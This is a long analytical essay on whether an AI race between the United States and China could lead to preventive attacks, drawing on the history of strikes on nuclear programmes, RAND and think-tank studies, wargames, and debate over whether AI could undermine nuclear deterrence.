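Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of a state without nuclear weapons. Many of these, including the Allied attacks on a heavy water plant in occupied Norway and Iraq's raids on Iran's Bushehr power station in the 1980s, came during wars that had begun for other reasons. They show that states already at war will bomb nuclear sites, but the total does not measure how often such sites cause wars.

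Without those, his survey and later news reports give about six campaigns since 1945. Israel bombed Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. The United States hit Iraqi sites in 1993 and, with Britain, in 1998, as part of a long confrontation over inspections. The other two were the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. That averages roughly one campaign every thirteen or fourteen years worldwide, although two came within the last two years. Israel or the United States took part in all six.

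Serious planning without an attack was at least as common. Apart from the American plans against China, Fuhrmann describes these cases:

| Possible attacker | Target | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 1967 | Israel's Dimona reactor | Egypt had attack plans, possibly with Soviet help |
| Soviet Union, 1970s | South Africa's Y Plant | Moscow asked for American help and did not get it |
| India, 1982 to 1987 | Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant | Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but India dropped it at the last minute |
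| Pakistan, 1984 | Indian nuclear sites | Officials considered an attack |
| United States, 1994 | North Korean nuclear sites | Washington was ready to risk war, but a diplomatic deal ended the crisis |

There are probably more plans that were never carried out, because governments keep such plans secret for decades, while a bombed reactor is hard to hide. The share of plans that end in attack is therefore lower than any list like this implies. *Historical Trends on Preemption* disputes the common view that preventive and preemptive wars are rare, and mentions forgotten episodes such as Polish and French thinking about a preventive war against Hitler, though that is another war that governments considered but did not start.

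Fuhrmann and Kreps find that states are more likely to attack when they think the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. A past violent conflict between the two countries also makes an attack more likely. The estimated effect of past conflict is 2.845 in their statistical model, with a standard error of 1.006, so the plausible range is about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain, as expected with so few attacks. In 2020, other researchers reran the original code on the original data and got the same figures, which confirms the calculation but not the choice of cases.

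They also find no sign that the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. This seems to conflict with the individual histories. Fear of a wider war helped dissuade the United States from attacking China and North Korea, and fear of condemnation influenced India's decision about Kahuta and Bush's about Syria. RAND gives another example, from a preemptive decision. In October 1973 Israel chose not to strike Egypt first because the political repercussions outweighed a considerable military advantage. Perhaps the size of the threat determines which programmes a government considers attacking, and the likely repercussions matter mainly in the final decision. A statistical comparison across many pairs of countries could then easily miss the effect of those repercussions.

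A later dataset, described on Georgia Tech's website, collects cases in which governments captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to keep a rival from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries have done this, against nine national programmes. Many governments that would not bomb a laboratory may be willing to target its scientists.

### Targets that already have nuclear weapons

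Ten states have built nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. At least some officials in rival countries wanted to attack seven of them: the Soviet Union, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. No rival bombed any of the seven before it had a nuclear weapon. Rivals did bomb the nuclear programmes of Iraq, Syria and Iran, and none of those three countries has a nuclear weapon. The bombing may have helped to stop them from getting one, or the attackers may have chosen programmes that were already weak.

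There are very few examples of states considering an attack on a rival that already had the bomb. Fuhrmann lists the American debate about the Soviet Union, the Soviet threat to China in 1969, and Libya's wish to bomb Dimona after the Osirak raid, though Libya could not find a partner. None of these led to an attack. In his survey, only Iraq attacked, firing Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 Gulf War, and they missed by a long way.

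Three cases of restraint are weak evidence. If each had a one-in-three chance of ending in an attack, all three would still have ended peacefully about 30 per cent of the time. Libya probably lacked the means to attack anyway. Fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain all the restraint. In 1950 the Soviet Union could barely reach the United States with a nuclear weapon, and the size of its army did more to discourage an attack than its few bombs did.

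Nuclear weapons do not rule out every kind of attack. In May 2025 India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan during a conflict that lasted only days. Perry World House notes that such conventional fighting between nuclear powers is rare. A government might likewise expect a limited attack on a rival's AI programme to stay limited. But no state has destroyed the most prized programme of a nuclear-armed great power to stop it from getting stronger.

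### How well the comparison with AI holds

Most of the strikes since 1945 hit a small number of industrial plants in countries that couldn't retaliate on a large scale. In an AI race between the United States and China, both sides have nuclear weapons, and the record suggests that this favours restraint. The AI programmes also belong largely to private companies, but their commercial character gives them less protection than one might expect. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, which Iraq was building under international safeguards and officially for civilian purposes. Iraq bombed the power station at Bushehr, which West German companies had helped to build.

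AI programmes look more like Iran's nuclear programme than Iraq's or Syria's, because they depend on many sites. Iran's missing uranium is perhaps the closest parallel to a trained AI model, since it may have survived even though the plants that produced it are in ruins. A model would be easier still to preserve, because its developers can store copies in several places before anyone attacks, and this weakens the reason to attack.

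The progress of an AI programme is also harder to see than that of a nuclear programme. In 1964 the Americans had misunderstood much of China's nuclear programme, but they could tell a test was coming from a tower more than 300 feet high at the Lop Nur test site. An AI company doesn't need a test tower, and there may be no single event, like a first nuclear test, that marks when power shifts. A rival government may then act too late, as in Bas and Coe's model, or on a false suspicion, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. But Perry World House points out that some of the standards and tests for commercial AI are already public, which is rarely true of secret weapons programmes.

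Fuhrmann's two main predictors of attack are a history of violence and an authoritarian target. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953, and China is authoritarian, so by these measures an American attack on China is more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States. Every attack he lists on a state without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy. But he could not include a case in which a democracy seemed about to gain lasting dominance over everyone else, because none has occurred.

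The greatest difference may be in what the attacker fears. Robert Johnson could reassure his colleagues that a few Chinese bombs would leave American power intact. A government that believed AI was about to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage could not make that argument. Attacks on nuclear programmes were rare in a period when states could usually tolerate a rival's success, so that low rate may understate the danger if leaders believe they could not tolerate a rival's success in AI.

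## Why falling behind in AI could lead a government to attack

No state has yet come close to gaining the kind of lead that some people expect from AI, so the history of nuclear programmes is only a partial guide to how governments would react. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that researchers have studied AGI's effect on US-China competition less rigorously than other questions about the technology.

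Existing research mostly emphasizes what leaders believe about AI. A government that expects AI to determine who dominates the world might start a war over a system that would have fallen short of that expectation. It would have little reason to attack a rival over AI if it considered the technology useful but ordinary, even if AI later proved decisive.

### Four conditions for an attack

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the conditions under which a government might attack. They leave technical questions aside, assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues, and ask how it would affect relations between states. Four factors matter in their framework: how leaders expect the balance of power to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and how likely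 conflict with the rival seems even without an attack.

In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes a revised version of the study on the expected shift in power. The danger is greater if leaders think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and greater still if they expect the change to come fast and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a government that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

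Karl Mueller, who also writes on this subject for RAND, lists what AGI's advocates expect it to give a state in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). There are four capabilities:

- military and cyber weapons that other states can't defend against
- defences that would protect the state from attack, even from a large nuclear strike
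- economic growth fast enough to change the distribution of world power in its favour
- tools for controlling information that could manipulate a rival's political system.

Economic growth, missile defence and political manipulation would probably frighten a rival in different ways. Economic growth would take years to change the military balance, which leaves time for a bargain that could prevent war. A working defence against nuclear missiles would change the balance much more suddenly. China's leaders might fear political manipulation as much as any weapon, since their power depends heavily on controlling information.

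An attack works only if it stops the rival's rise or delays it long enough to matter. Whether it can depends partly on how developers reach AGI. If they need enormous data centres, an attacker has large, visible targets. But if they mainly need a new method, a few surviving researchers could preserve it.

A government that attacks risks retaliation and a general war, but some attacks on AI could carry very little risk. Mueller points out that defences deter an attacker only if it has something to lose by attacking. A government that risks almost nothing with a cyberattack may try one even when it will probably fail.

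Leaders also have to judge what a stronger rival would do. They may expect it to start a war, or to make demands so heavy that giving in would be nearly as bad as war. Britain's atomic bomb alarmed American officials less than China's did, because they didn't expect Britain to threaten the United States with it.

A rough rule combines the four conditions. Let p be the chance that the rival gains a decisive lead if nobody stops it, h the chance that it then does what the government fears, and L the harm this would cause. Let q be the chance that an attack prevents this outcome. Finally, let e be the chance that the attack leads to a general war, and W the harm from that war. If the attack's other costs are small, attacking looks better than waiting when:

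q × p × h × L > e × W

Suppose leaders think domination by the rival would be as bad as a general war, so that L equals W. If p and h are both 0.5 and q is 0.4, they would accept up to a 10 per cent chance of general war. If they doubt that AI will be so powerful and put p at 0.05, they would accept only 1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the risk leaders would accept depends on how powerful they expect AI to be. No government could be confident that bombing a nuclear power carried less than a 1 per cent chance of general war, though it might think a well-hidden cyberattack was that safe.

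### Preventing a monopoly or preserving one

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The abstract of the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this conclusion but applies it to preventive attacks, a broader category than preventive wars because some attacks don't lead to war.

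Before anyone has AGI, a state that is behind would have to base an attack on a forecast. Once a state has AGI, it has seen what the technology can do and may be able to use it in the attack. This helps explain the finding, which is surprising at first because the state that is behind seems to have more to fear.

The rough rule shows which of these differences matters most. In the table, the state with a monopoly is almost sure that its rival will catch up, but it has only half as much to lose, because a rival that catches up would restore the balance of power without becoming dominant.

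| Situation | p | h | q | L as a share of W | Highest acceptable chance of general war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State that is behind and mostly doubts AGI | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 1% |
| State that is behind and gives its rival an even chance of dominance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 10% |
| State with a monopoly, if AGI does not help it attack | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 9% |
| State with a monopoly, if AGI doubles the attack's chance of success | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 18% |

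With these numbers, greater certainty alone doesn't make the state with the monopoly more willing to attack than a worried state that is behind. It becomes more willing if AGI makes the attack more likely to succeed, and it would also if AGI protected it from retaliation. The finding may therefore depend a good deal on how useful AGI is in war, which experts disagree about.

The closest precedent is the American atomic monopoly, which ended in 1949 without a war. That is mildly reassuring, but the bombs of the time could not have defeated the Soviet Union, and a state with AGI might have a better chance of defeating its rival.

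If Burdette and Demelash are right, the acceleration claim has a further problem. The most dangerous period could begin when the first state gets AGI and last until its rival catches up, submits or makes a deal. Getting AGI sooner would bring that period forward. The leader in the race, currently the United States, would also be the likelier attacker. Even a small added probability of war could be large compared with the annual risk of nuclear war from other causes, which is also low.

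### The Manhattan Trap

Some Americans want their government to build superintelligence first because they expect it to be decisive in war. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who believes this should expect a rival to attack.

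If the racers' assumptions are right, superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and care above all about their own survival. For the United States, a decisive advantage over China or Russia would have to include a way around their nuclear weapons, since otherwise those countries could still threaten to destroy American cities. The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, because if it came gradually, rivals could keep up, or see it coming and interfere.

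China would then see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and would have to act before the project succeeded. A full nuclear war would be as bad for China as losing the race, but a limited attack on data centres and chip factories might not lead to one. Katzke and Futerman think China could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. They call such an attack preemptive, though the usual term is preventive.

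They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals might not understand what superintelligence means. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race against them.
- It might hide how close it was to success. They consider this unlikely, given the energy, equipment and people such a project would need.
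- China might think its own chances of winning were good enough to make an attack unnecessary. That would require a very close race, with almost all resources going into speed and hardly any time left for safety.

The argument works well against the most extreme case for racing. If a government claims that superintelligence would let it dominate every other state, it can't easily claim that other states have nothing to fear. Fearon, whose theory of war was discussed earlier, reaches a similar conclusion in a chapter for Perry World House. He writes that if people may imagine AGI having any power that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing wouldn't make much sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with an AGI that powerful. He takes this as a reason to limit what people imagine AGI could do.

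The argument is weaker as a prediction that China would attack. Believing that superintelligence is decisive is enough to make a government want it, but to justify an attack, the government would also need a good chance of success and a tolerable risk of escalation. Katzke and Futerman show that a limited attack could be rational, but they do not show that a government has that option. China could share all of the racers' beliefs and still not attack if it expected a strike on data centres to delay the Americans by six months and carry a one-in-five chance of nuclear war.

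The first way out also applies in more cases than they allow. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the assumptions behind the case for racing, and the one about rivals is that another state is already racing or is likely to do so later. A government could therefore race against a rival that hasn't yet grasped the stakes, hoping to finish before it does. This would be risky, because the rival might not grasp them until it saw that government close to success, and it would then have the least time to do anything except attack.

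Many supporters of a race want something short of domination, such as better weapons or a stronger economy. Katzke and Futerman do not object to a general lead in technology. They think outsiders could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, which is doubtful because the companies that want to build superintelligence also sell their models for everyday work. China might look at these companies' data centres and fear that a superintelligence project is under way, or notice nothing unusual until late.

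Securing an American AI project against spying also gives China more reason to attack. If China can steal the project's results, it can keep up without attacking, but the United States gains little from racing. Better security may help the United States keep its lead, and it makes theft by terrorists and criminals harder, but it could also remove one of the less violent ways for a great power that is behind to protect itself.

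### Reasons to expect restraint

Rendall and colleagues doubt that leaders would start a war over what sounds like science fiction. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Leaders' disbelief therefore reduces the risk of war mainly while there is little visible evidence that AI could be decisive, and it could disappear quickly once such evidence appeared.

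Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might also be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy what they can and use the technology more effectively. In that case, an attack would destroy the research China hoped to exploit, so China would prioritize spying instead. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

Following a rival in AI makes sense only if coming second is tolerable. A state six months behind loses little if armies take years to adopt AI, but it could lose everything if the leader's AI improved itself so fast that nobody could catch up. Mueller expects slow adoption. He doesn't think AGI will appear before the 2030s, and he assumes that economies, armies and governments will need more than a few years after that to absorb it.

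Fearon also expects that putting ideas into practice will be slow. If an AGI designed a brilliant way to use swarms of drones, people would still have to build the factories and make thousands of decisions about production, training and command. He doubts that even explosive growth would let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If he is right, a government that falls behind in AI would lose wealth and influence but could still protect itself from conquest.

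Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also argues that armies adapt to what their enemies do, which limits how easily even a perfect intelligence could win. If policymakers agree, preventive war over AGI should be unlikely. But leaders who hear from AI companies that AGI will bring total victory may not agree, and they could start a war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage that would never have appeared.

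Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that AI will transform the world, they may make an attack more likely, but if they keep quiet, leaders may be unprepared. He says a common reaction is that keeping people in the dark would be crazy. The dilemma is probably less severe than it looks, since a leader can learn both that AI is powerful and that an attack on it would probably fail.

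### What leaders say and what they do

President Trump has often talked about winning the AI race. In September 2026, when some people were calling for a slowdown, he said, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so." That sounds more like confidence than fear. But it is hard to tell from such remarks what he believes about superintelligence, because talk of winning also helps justify light regulation and pleases an important industry.

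High-stakes decisions are better evidence, and they suggest that Washington doesn't expect AI to decide the fate of nations soon. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips and has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In early 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss all federal employees still on probation, including most of the government's AI staff. A government that expected to lose its independence to Chinese AI within a few years is unlikely to have done either. It would more likely have put its AI laboratories under tight secrecy, as the United States did with its atomic scientists in the 1940s, and Rendall and colleagues see nothing on that scale in the United States or China.

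They find even less sign of a race in China, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, who thinks people associated with the United States have created almost all of the story that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Some of these people may believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat for commercial reasons. The public record can't rule out a secret Chinese programme. They also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

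China's government has also endorsed warnings about losing control of AI. In October 2023 it launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control. The next month it joined the United States and other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

Statements like these show which concerns a government is willing to endorse in public, but not what Xi Jinping would do in a crisis. They are also too general to show whether Chinese leaders take superintelligence seriously. The statements express a fear of losing control of AI rather than of American domination. A government that fears losing control has good reason to negotiate limits. It might also want to stop an American project it considered reckless, even if it didn't mind the Americans being ahead.

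There is clear evidence that leaders in both countries think AI is important, but little evidence that either government thinks it must win the race or be conquered. A preventive attack is therefore unlikely at present. This evidence is a weaker guide to the future, because leaders' beliefs could change within months if AI suddenly transformed a war or an economy.

### When people play the governments

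Researchers can ask people to play leaders who are sure that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI, since they cannot observe real ones. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 sessions of such a game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe the lessons in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*.

Players form four teams. Two represent governments, usually the United States and China, and two represent technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and decides how to spend its AI research capacity. It can keep some choices secret. All the teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have done. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and scores for each team's diplomatic, military and cyber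 power. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

The teams usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese bloc. In "quite a few games", the bloc that was behind attacked to stop the leader from getting transformative AI. The facilitators' example is a joint cyber operation by China and Tencent to halt Alphabet's project or steal its results, though they also mention physical attacks. In their summary, they write that the losing side often used military action. They give no count for either statement, so the rate of attack in these games is unknown.

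Military force seldom played a major part before the end of the game, and when it did, the dispute was usually over Taiwan. China was more likely to attack physically when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety, which fits a fear of losing control of AI better than a fear of losing the race. More than one team often reached transformative AI in the last turn, so the race didn't always produce the single winner that players had feared. Stealing a rival's models or research was among the most common events.

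The facilitators say that running the games made them much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. But there are good reasons to discount the games as a forecast. The game's designers also ran the sessions, judged the players' actions and wrote the study. They designed the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and they kept written records of only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the players worked on AI, were training to do so or were already interested in it, and five sessions took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common.

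The rules may also make attacks more attractive than they would be in reality. Players know that transformative AI is possible because it is at the top of the game's list of technologies, so they lack the skepticism that may restrain real leaders. A player who attacks in the last turn also doesn't face retaliation. But players have no voters, generals or national pride pushing them towards war, which may make them less likely to attack than real leaders.

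Such games are better at showing how a war could start than how likely it is. They can reveal a sequence that planners had missed, such as two American companies provoking China as they compete. They can also show that sensible people with certain beliefs and little time find an attack reasonable. Another hundred sessions with similar players and the same rules would not show how often real governments would reach the same conclusion.

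RAND's exercises on the day after AGI bear more directly on the role of belief. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants disagreed about how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Their advice depended on how much time they thought there was, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Participants who thought the first state to get it would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Such a response need not mean an attack, but those procedures are where someone like Robert Johnson, who questioned the case for attacking China's nuclear programme in 1964, would have the chance to object.

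## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power, and what fear of it would do

A lead in AI would be far more frightening if it let one great power disarm another. As long as a country can retaliate by destroying some of an attacker's cities, no rival can safely conquer it, however good the rival's AI is. AI probably won't make a disarming first strike reliable in the next few years. But a government that fears such a strike may handle its own nuclear weapons more dangerously, even if the fear is mistaken.

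In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, former White House official Nikita Lalwani described three ways to undo a secure second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons before they launch, disable the systems leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight. AI might help with all three, and an attacker would probably have to combine them.

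### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, and a modern submarine makes very little noise compared with the ocean around it. Lalwani's co-author, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines sometimes collide because they can't detect each other. AI might pick out a submarine by combining sonar with fainter evidence, such as a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field or a slight wake in a satellite's radar image. But this would take sensors across tens of millions of square miles of ocean, including waters the other side patrols.

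The defender can jam those sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where their own forces protect them. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses one has probably failed. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another twenty years.

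Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and AI is well suited to sorting them. Pictures of China's launchers on parade in Beijing could be used to train an AI to recognise them. The attacker doesn't need to know exactly where a truck is. In most published models, it bombards the whole area where the truck might be with nuclear warheads, so it would need fewer warheads if AI narrowed that area.

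Some of the countermeasures are cheap. The defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys, hide trucks in tunnels and use the radio less. It can also make the trucks faster. In open country, doubling the distance a truck travels between sightings quadruples the area it could be in. A country well behind in AI could do all of this.

### Disabling command systems and stopping missiles

A nuclear command system detects attacks, informs leaders and carries their orders to the forces. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI might help an attacker track mobile command posts, or break into networks and delay a response.

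Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken a command system, and the hardest to judge. An attacker would need access for a long time, and a defender that discovered the intrusion might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real networks. Defenders keep separate backup systems, some of which may not be digital, and can use AI to find their own weaknesses.

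Disabling communications would also leave the weapons intact, so the attacker would have to destroy them before the defender restored contact. Killing the leaders might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to retaliate if its leaders were dead. According to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), American leaders can work from aircraft, and the president can order a strike before incoming warheads explode.

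Missile defence has to find and hit warheads travelling at about twenty times the speed of sound, usually in less than half an hour. Govind Pimpale's technical assessment, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the US stock at 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If the United States fires four at each warhead and their failures are independent, each warhead has about a 4 per cent chance of getting through. China has hundreds of missiles, but the whole US stock could engage only eleven warheads, with a 37 per cent chance that at least one would get through.

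AI could help a defender tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths and design cheaper interceptors. But its rivals can hide or falsify the test data the AI would learn from. They can also build more decoys, which usually cost much less than interceptors.

### Why Fearon expects deterrence to survive

In his chapter for Perry World House, Fearon argues that AGI will not undo the nuclear revolution, by which he means that rivals can destroy each other's cities without first defeating each other's armies. To escape that danger, a state would need either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects AGI to provide neither.

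A disarming strike would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right at about the same time. Nobody can rehearse destroying another country's nuclear forces, whereas people can improve an air traffic system by running it and correcting its faults. Even a very capable AI would therefore struggle to estimate the attack's chance of success, and a leader who ordered it would be risking whole cities on an estimate that nobody could check.

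The defender can also make itself less predictable. Fearon imagines a general who chooses his line of attack by tossing a coin in private. An AI couldn't know the result until the order went out. Commanders could also move missile trucks at random, which would leave fewer habits for an AI to learn.

Even if missile defence became excellent, states could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and Fearon suggests that a desperate government might smuggle small bombs into a rival's territory.

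Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, makes a stronger claim, that some problems of combining data from many sensors are too hard for any computer. If a radar satellite, a camera and a radio receiver each detect ten objects that might be missile trucks, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the three sets of detections, even before allowing for decoys and missed trucks. In an NPR interview carried by KBIA (2023), Geist also said that a bigger computer can't make up for knowledge you don't have. Herbert Lin's review of Geist's book makes the same point in its title, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025).

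Lack of knowledge seems to be a firmer limit on a disarming strike than lack of computing power. Computers often find good answers to problems they can't solve perfectly, such as planning delivery routes. A disarming strike needs a nearly perfect answer, but the problem may not be the hardest case theorists can construct. Winter-Levy says he isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. Geist also expects AI to improve deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" with the hope of perfect knowledge of the battlefield.

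North Korea, Fearon's example of a weak state that nuclear weapons protect from invasion, has also resisted coercion. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to make North Korea give up its own. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. He compares a nuclear confrontation to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

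North Korea's case suggests that an arsenal can deter an attack without being invulnerable, as long as the attacker can't be sure of destroying all of it. It's an imperfect test, because North Korea's conventional missiles could also do terrible damage to Seoul.

### The arithmetic of forty launchers

Even a very effective strike may fail to disarm a country. If the country has 40 missile launchers and an attack destroys each one independently with the same probability, the chance of destroying all of them is that probability raised to the 40th power.

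| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance of destroying all 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4 | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 0.04 | 96% |

To be 99 per cent sure of destroying every launcher, the attacker must miss no more than about one in 4,000. Other weapons make its task harder. If the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, but must also find four submarines and has a 90 per cent chance of finding each, its chance of complete success falls from 67 to 44 per cent.

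In a real attack, the launchers' fates wouldn't be independent, because the attacker might track them all with one system. Suppose the system works nine times in ten, and the attack then destroys each launcher with probability 0.99. In the remaining case, decoys fool the system and the probability falls to 0.59. The average probability is still 0.95, so two launchers still survive on average. But the chance of destroying all 40 rises from 13 to 60 per cent, because the successes are concentrated in the attacks where tracking works. There is also a one-in-ten chance that tracking fails and about sixteen launchers survive, which would almost never happen if their fates were independent.

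Dependence can also make complete success less likely. If the first explosions prompt the remaining crews to scatter or fire, destroying some launchers makes it harder to destroy the rest. The chance of destroying all 40 could then be below 13 per cent, even with the same average of two survivors. The attacker can't run a full test to find out which kind of dependence it faces.

How effective a strike has to be depends on how much retaliation leaders would accept. Winter-Levy says that academics mostly see little point in destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. But American governments have long thought limiting the damage worthwhile, since losing two cities is much less terrible than losing twenty. In the example where each launcher independently has a 0.95 probability of being destroyed, the chance that no more than two survive is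 68 per cent. A government willing to accept two surviving launchers would be more easily tempted to strike than one that insisted on destroying them all.

### The case that the balance could shift

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technology has for decades favoured counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. They also think better sensors are making concealment less reliable, especially for weaker countries with small arsenals.

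Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that attackers can now aim three or more warheads at one silo. Until recently the limit was two, because one warhead's explosion could wreck those arriving after it. If each warhead has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, an attack on 200 silos has about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all with two warheads per silo, and about an 82 per cent chance with three. The third warhead helps only if the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads arrive, and it doesn't help against missiles carried by submarines and trucks.

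Press doesn't regard submarines as permanently safe either. At times during the Cold War, the United States followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often didn't know how exposed its submarines were. Winter-Levy agrees that the Soviet navy adapted slowly, but says the American advantage was never enough to disarm the Soviet Union. This history weakens Fearon's case that threatened states will find countermeasures, because even a superpower may take years to realise it needs them. It also suggests that a temporary advantage needn't lead to an attack.

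Pimpale thinks AI could eventually make a disarming strike feasible, and that only the United States and China could attempt one. He argues that the easiest version would be a surprise attack in peacetime, when most missile trucks are in garrison and only a few submarines are at sea. He doesn't expect such an attack to destroy every weapon, so his case depends on missile defence. He thinks AI could make engineering so much cheaper that a great power could afford about 100,000 interceptors in space.

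Better missile defences would considerably improve an attacker's odds. If an attack again destroys each launcher with probability 0.95, each surviving launcher fires one warhead, and the attacker's defences stop 90 per cent of those warheads, the chance that none gets through is 82 per cent, up from 13 per cent without them. Defences that could never stop a full Russian or Chinese attack might stop what was left after a first strike.

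In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Pimpale argues that the danger depends on one country having a large lead in AI. In his longer assessment, he estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead. But he puts the current American lead over China at seven months. If the lead stayed that short, China would have similar AI well before the United States had finished preparing. He expects leads to grow as governments guard their secrets and AI helps improve itself, which is possible but uncertain.

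Rivals would also probably notice 100,000 interceptors in orbit. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could disguise weapons in space as, say, data centres, but concedes that spies might expose the scheme. He considers only whether a strike would be technically feasible, not whether any government would want to attempt one.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani take a position between Pimpale's and Fearon's. They expect deterrence to survive if AI improves gradually, but think very rapid improvement could leave the defender vulnerable for a time. The outcome depends on whether one country can turn better AI into a military advantage faster than the other can respond. In *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), they point out that even if AI improves very rapidly, the attacker's armed forces would still have to adopt it and find a way to test it.

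Some improvements would be hard for a rival to see. Building a huge missile defence gives other states time to react, but getting better at reading existing satellite images may give them no warning.

### What AI progress in 2026 changes

AI has advanced faster than Pimpale assumed. He described 2026 models as fairly reliable on software tasks of about an hour, and expected models to complete tasks of several days by the early 2030s. By late 2026, the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which is evidence against the view, which he reports as common, that AI lacks creativity in research.

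This progress makes some parts of a disarming strike seem closer, especially analysing surveillance data and finding flaws in computer networks. Defenders can use the same abilities to find those flaws first and to design better decoys. The progress does much less to help build sensors, satellites and interceptors faster. Pimpale himself expects that waiting for physical experiments would eventually limit how much AI could speed up weapons research. Success in mathematics also doesn't refute Geist's point about missing knowledge, because a proof needs no information about the world, while finding a truck in a tunnel may depend on information that nobody has collected.

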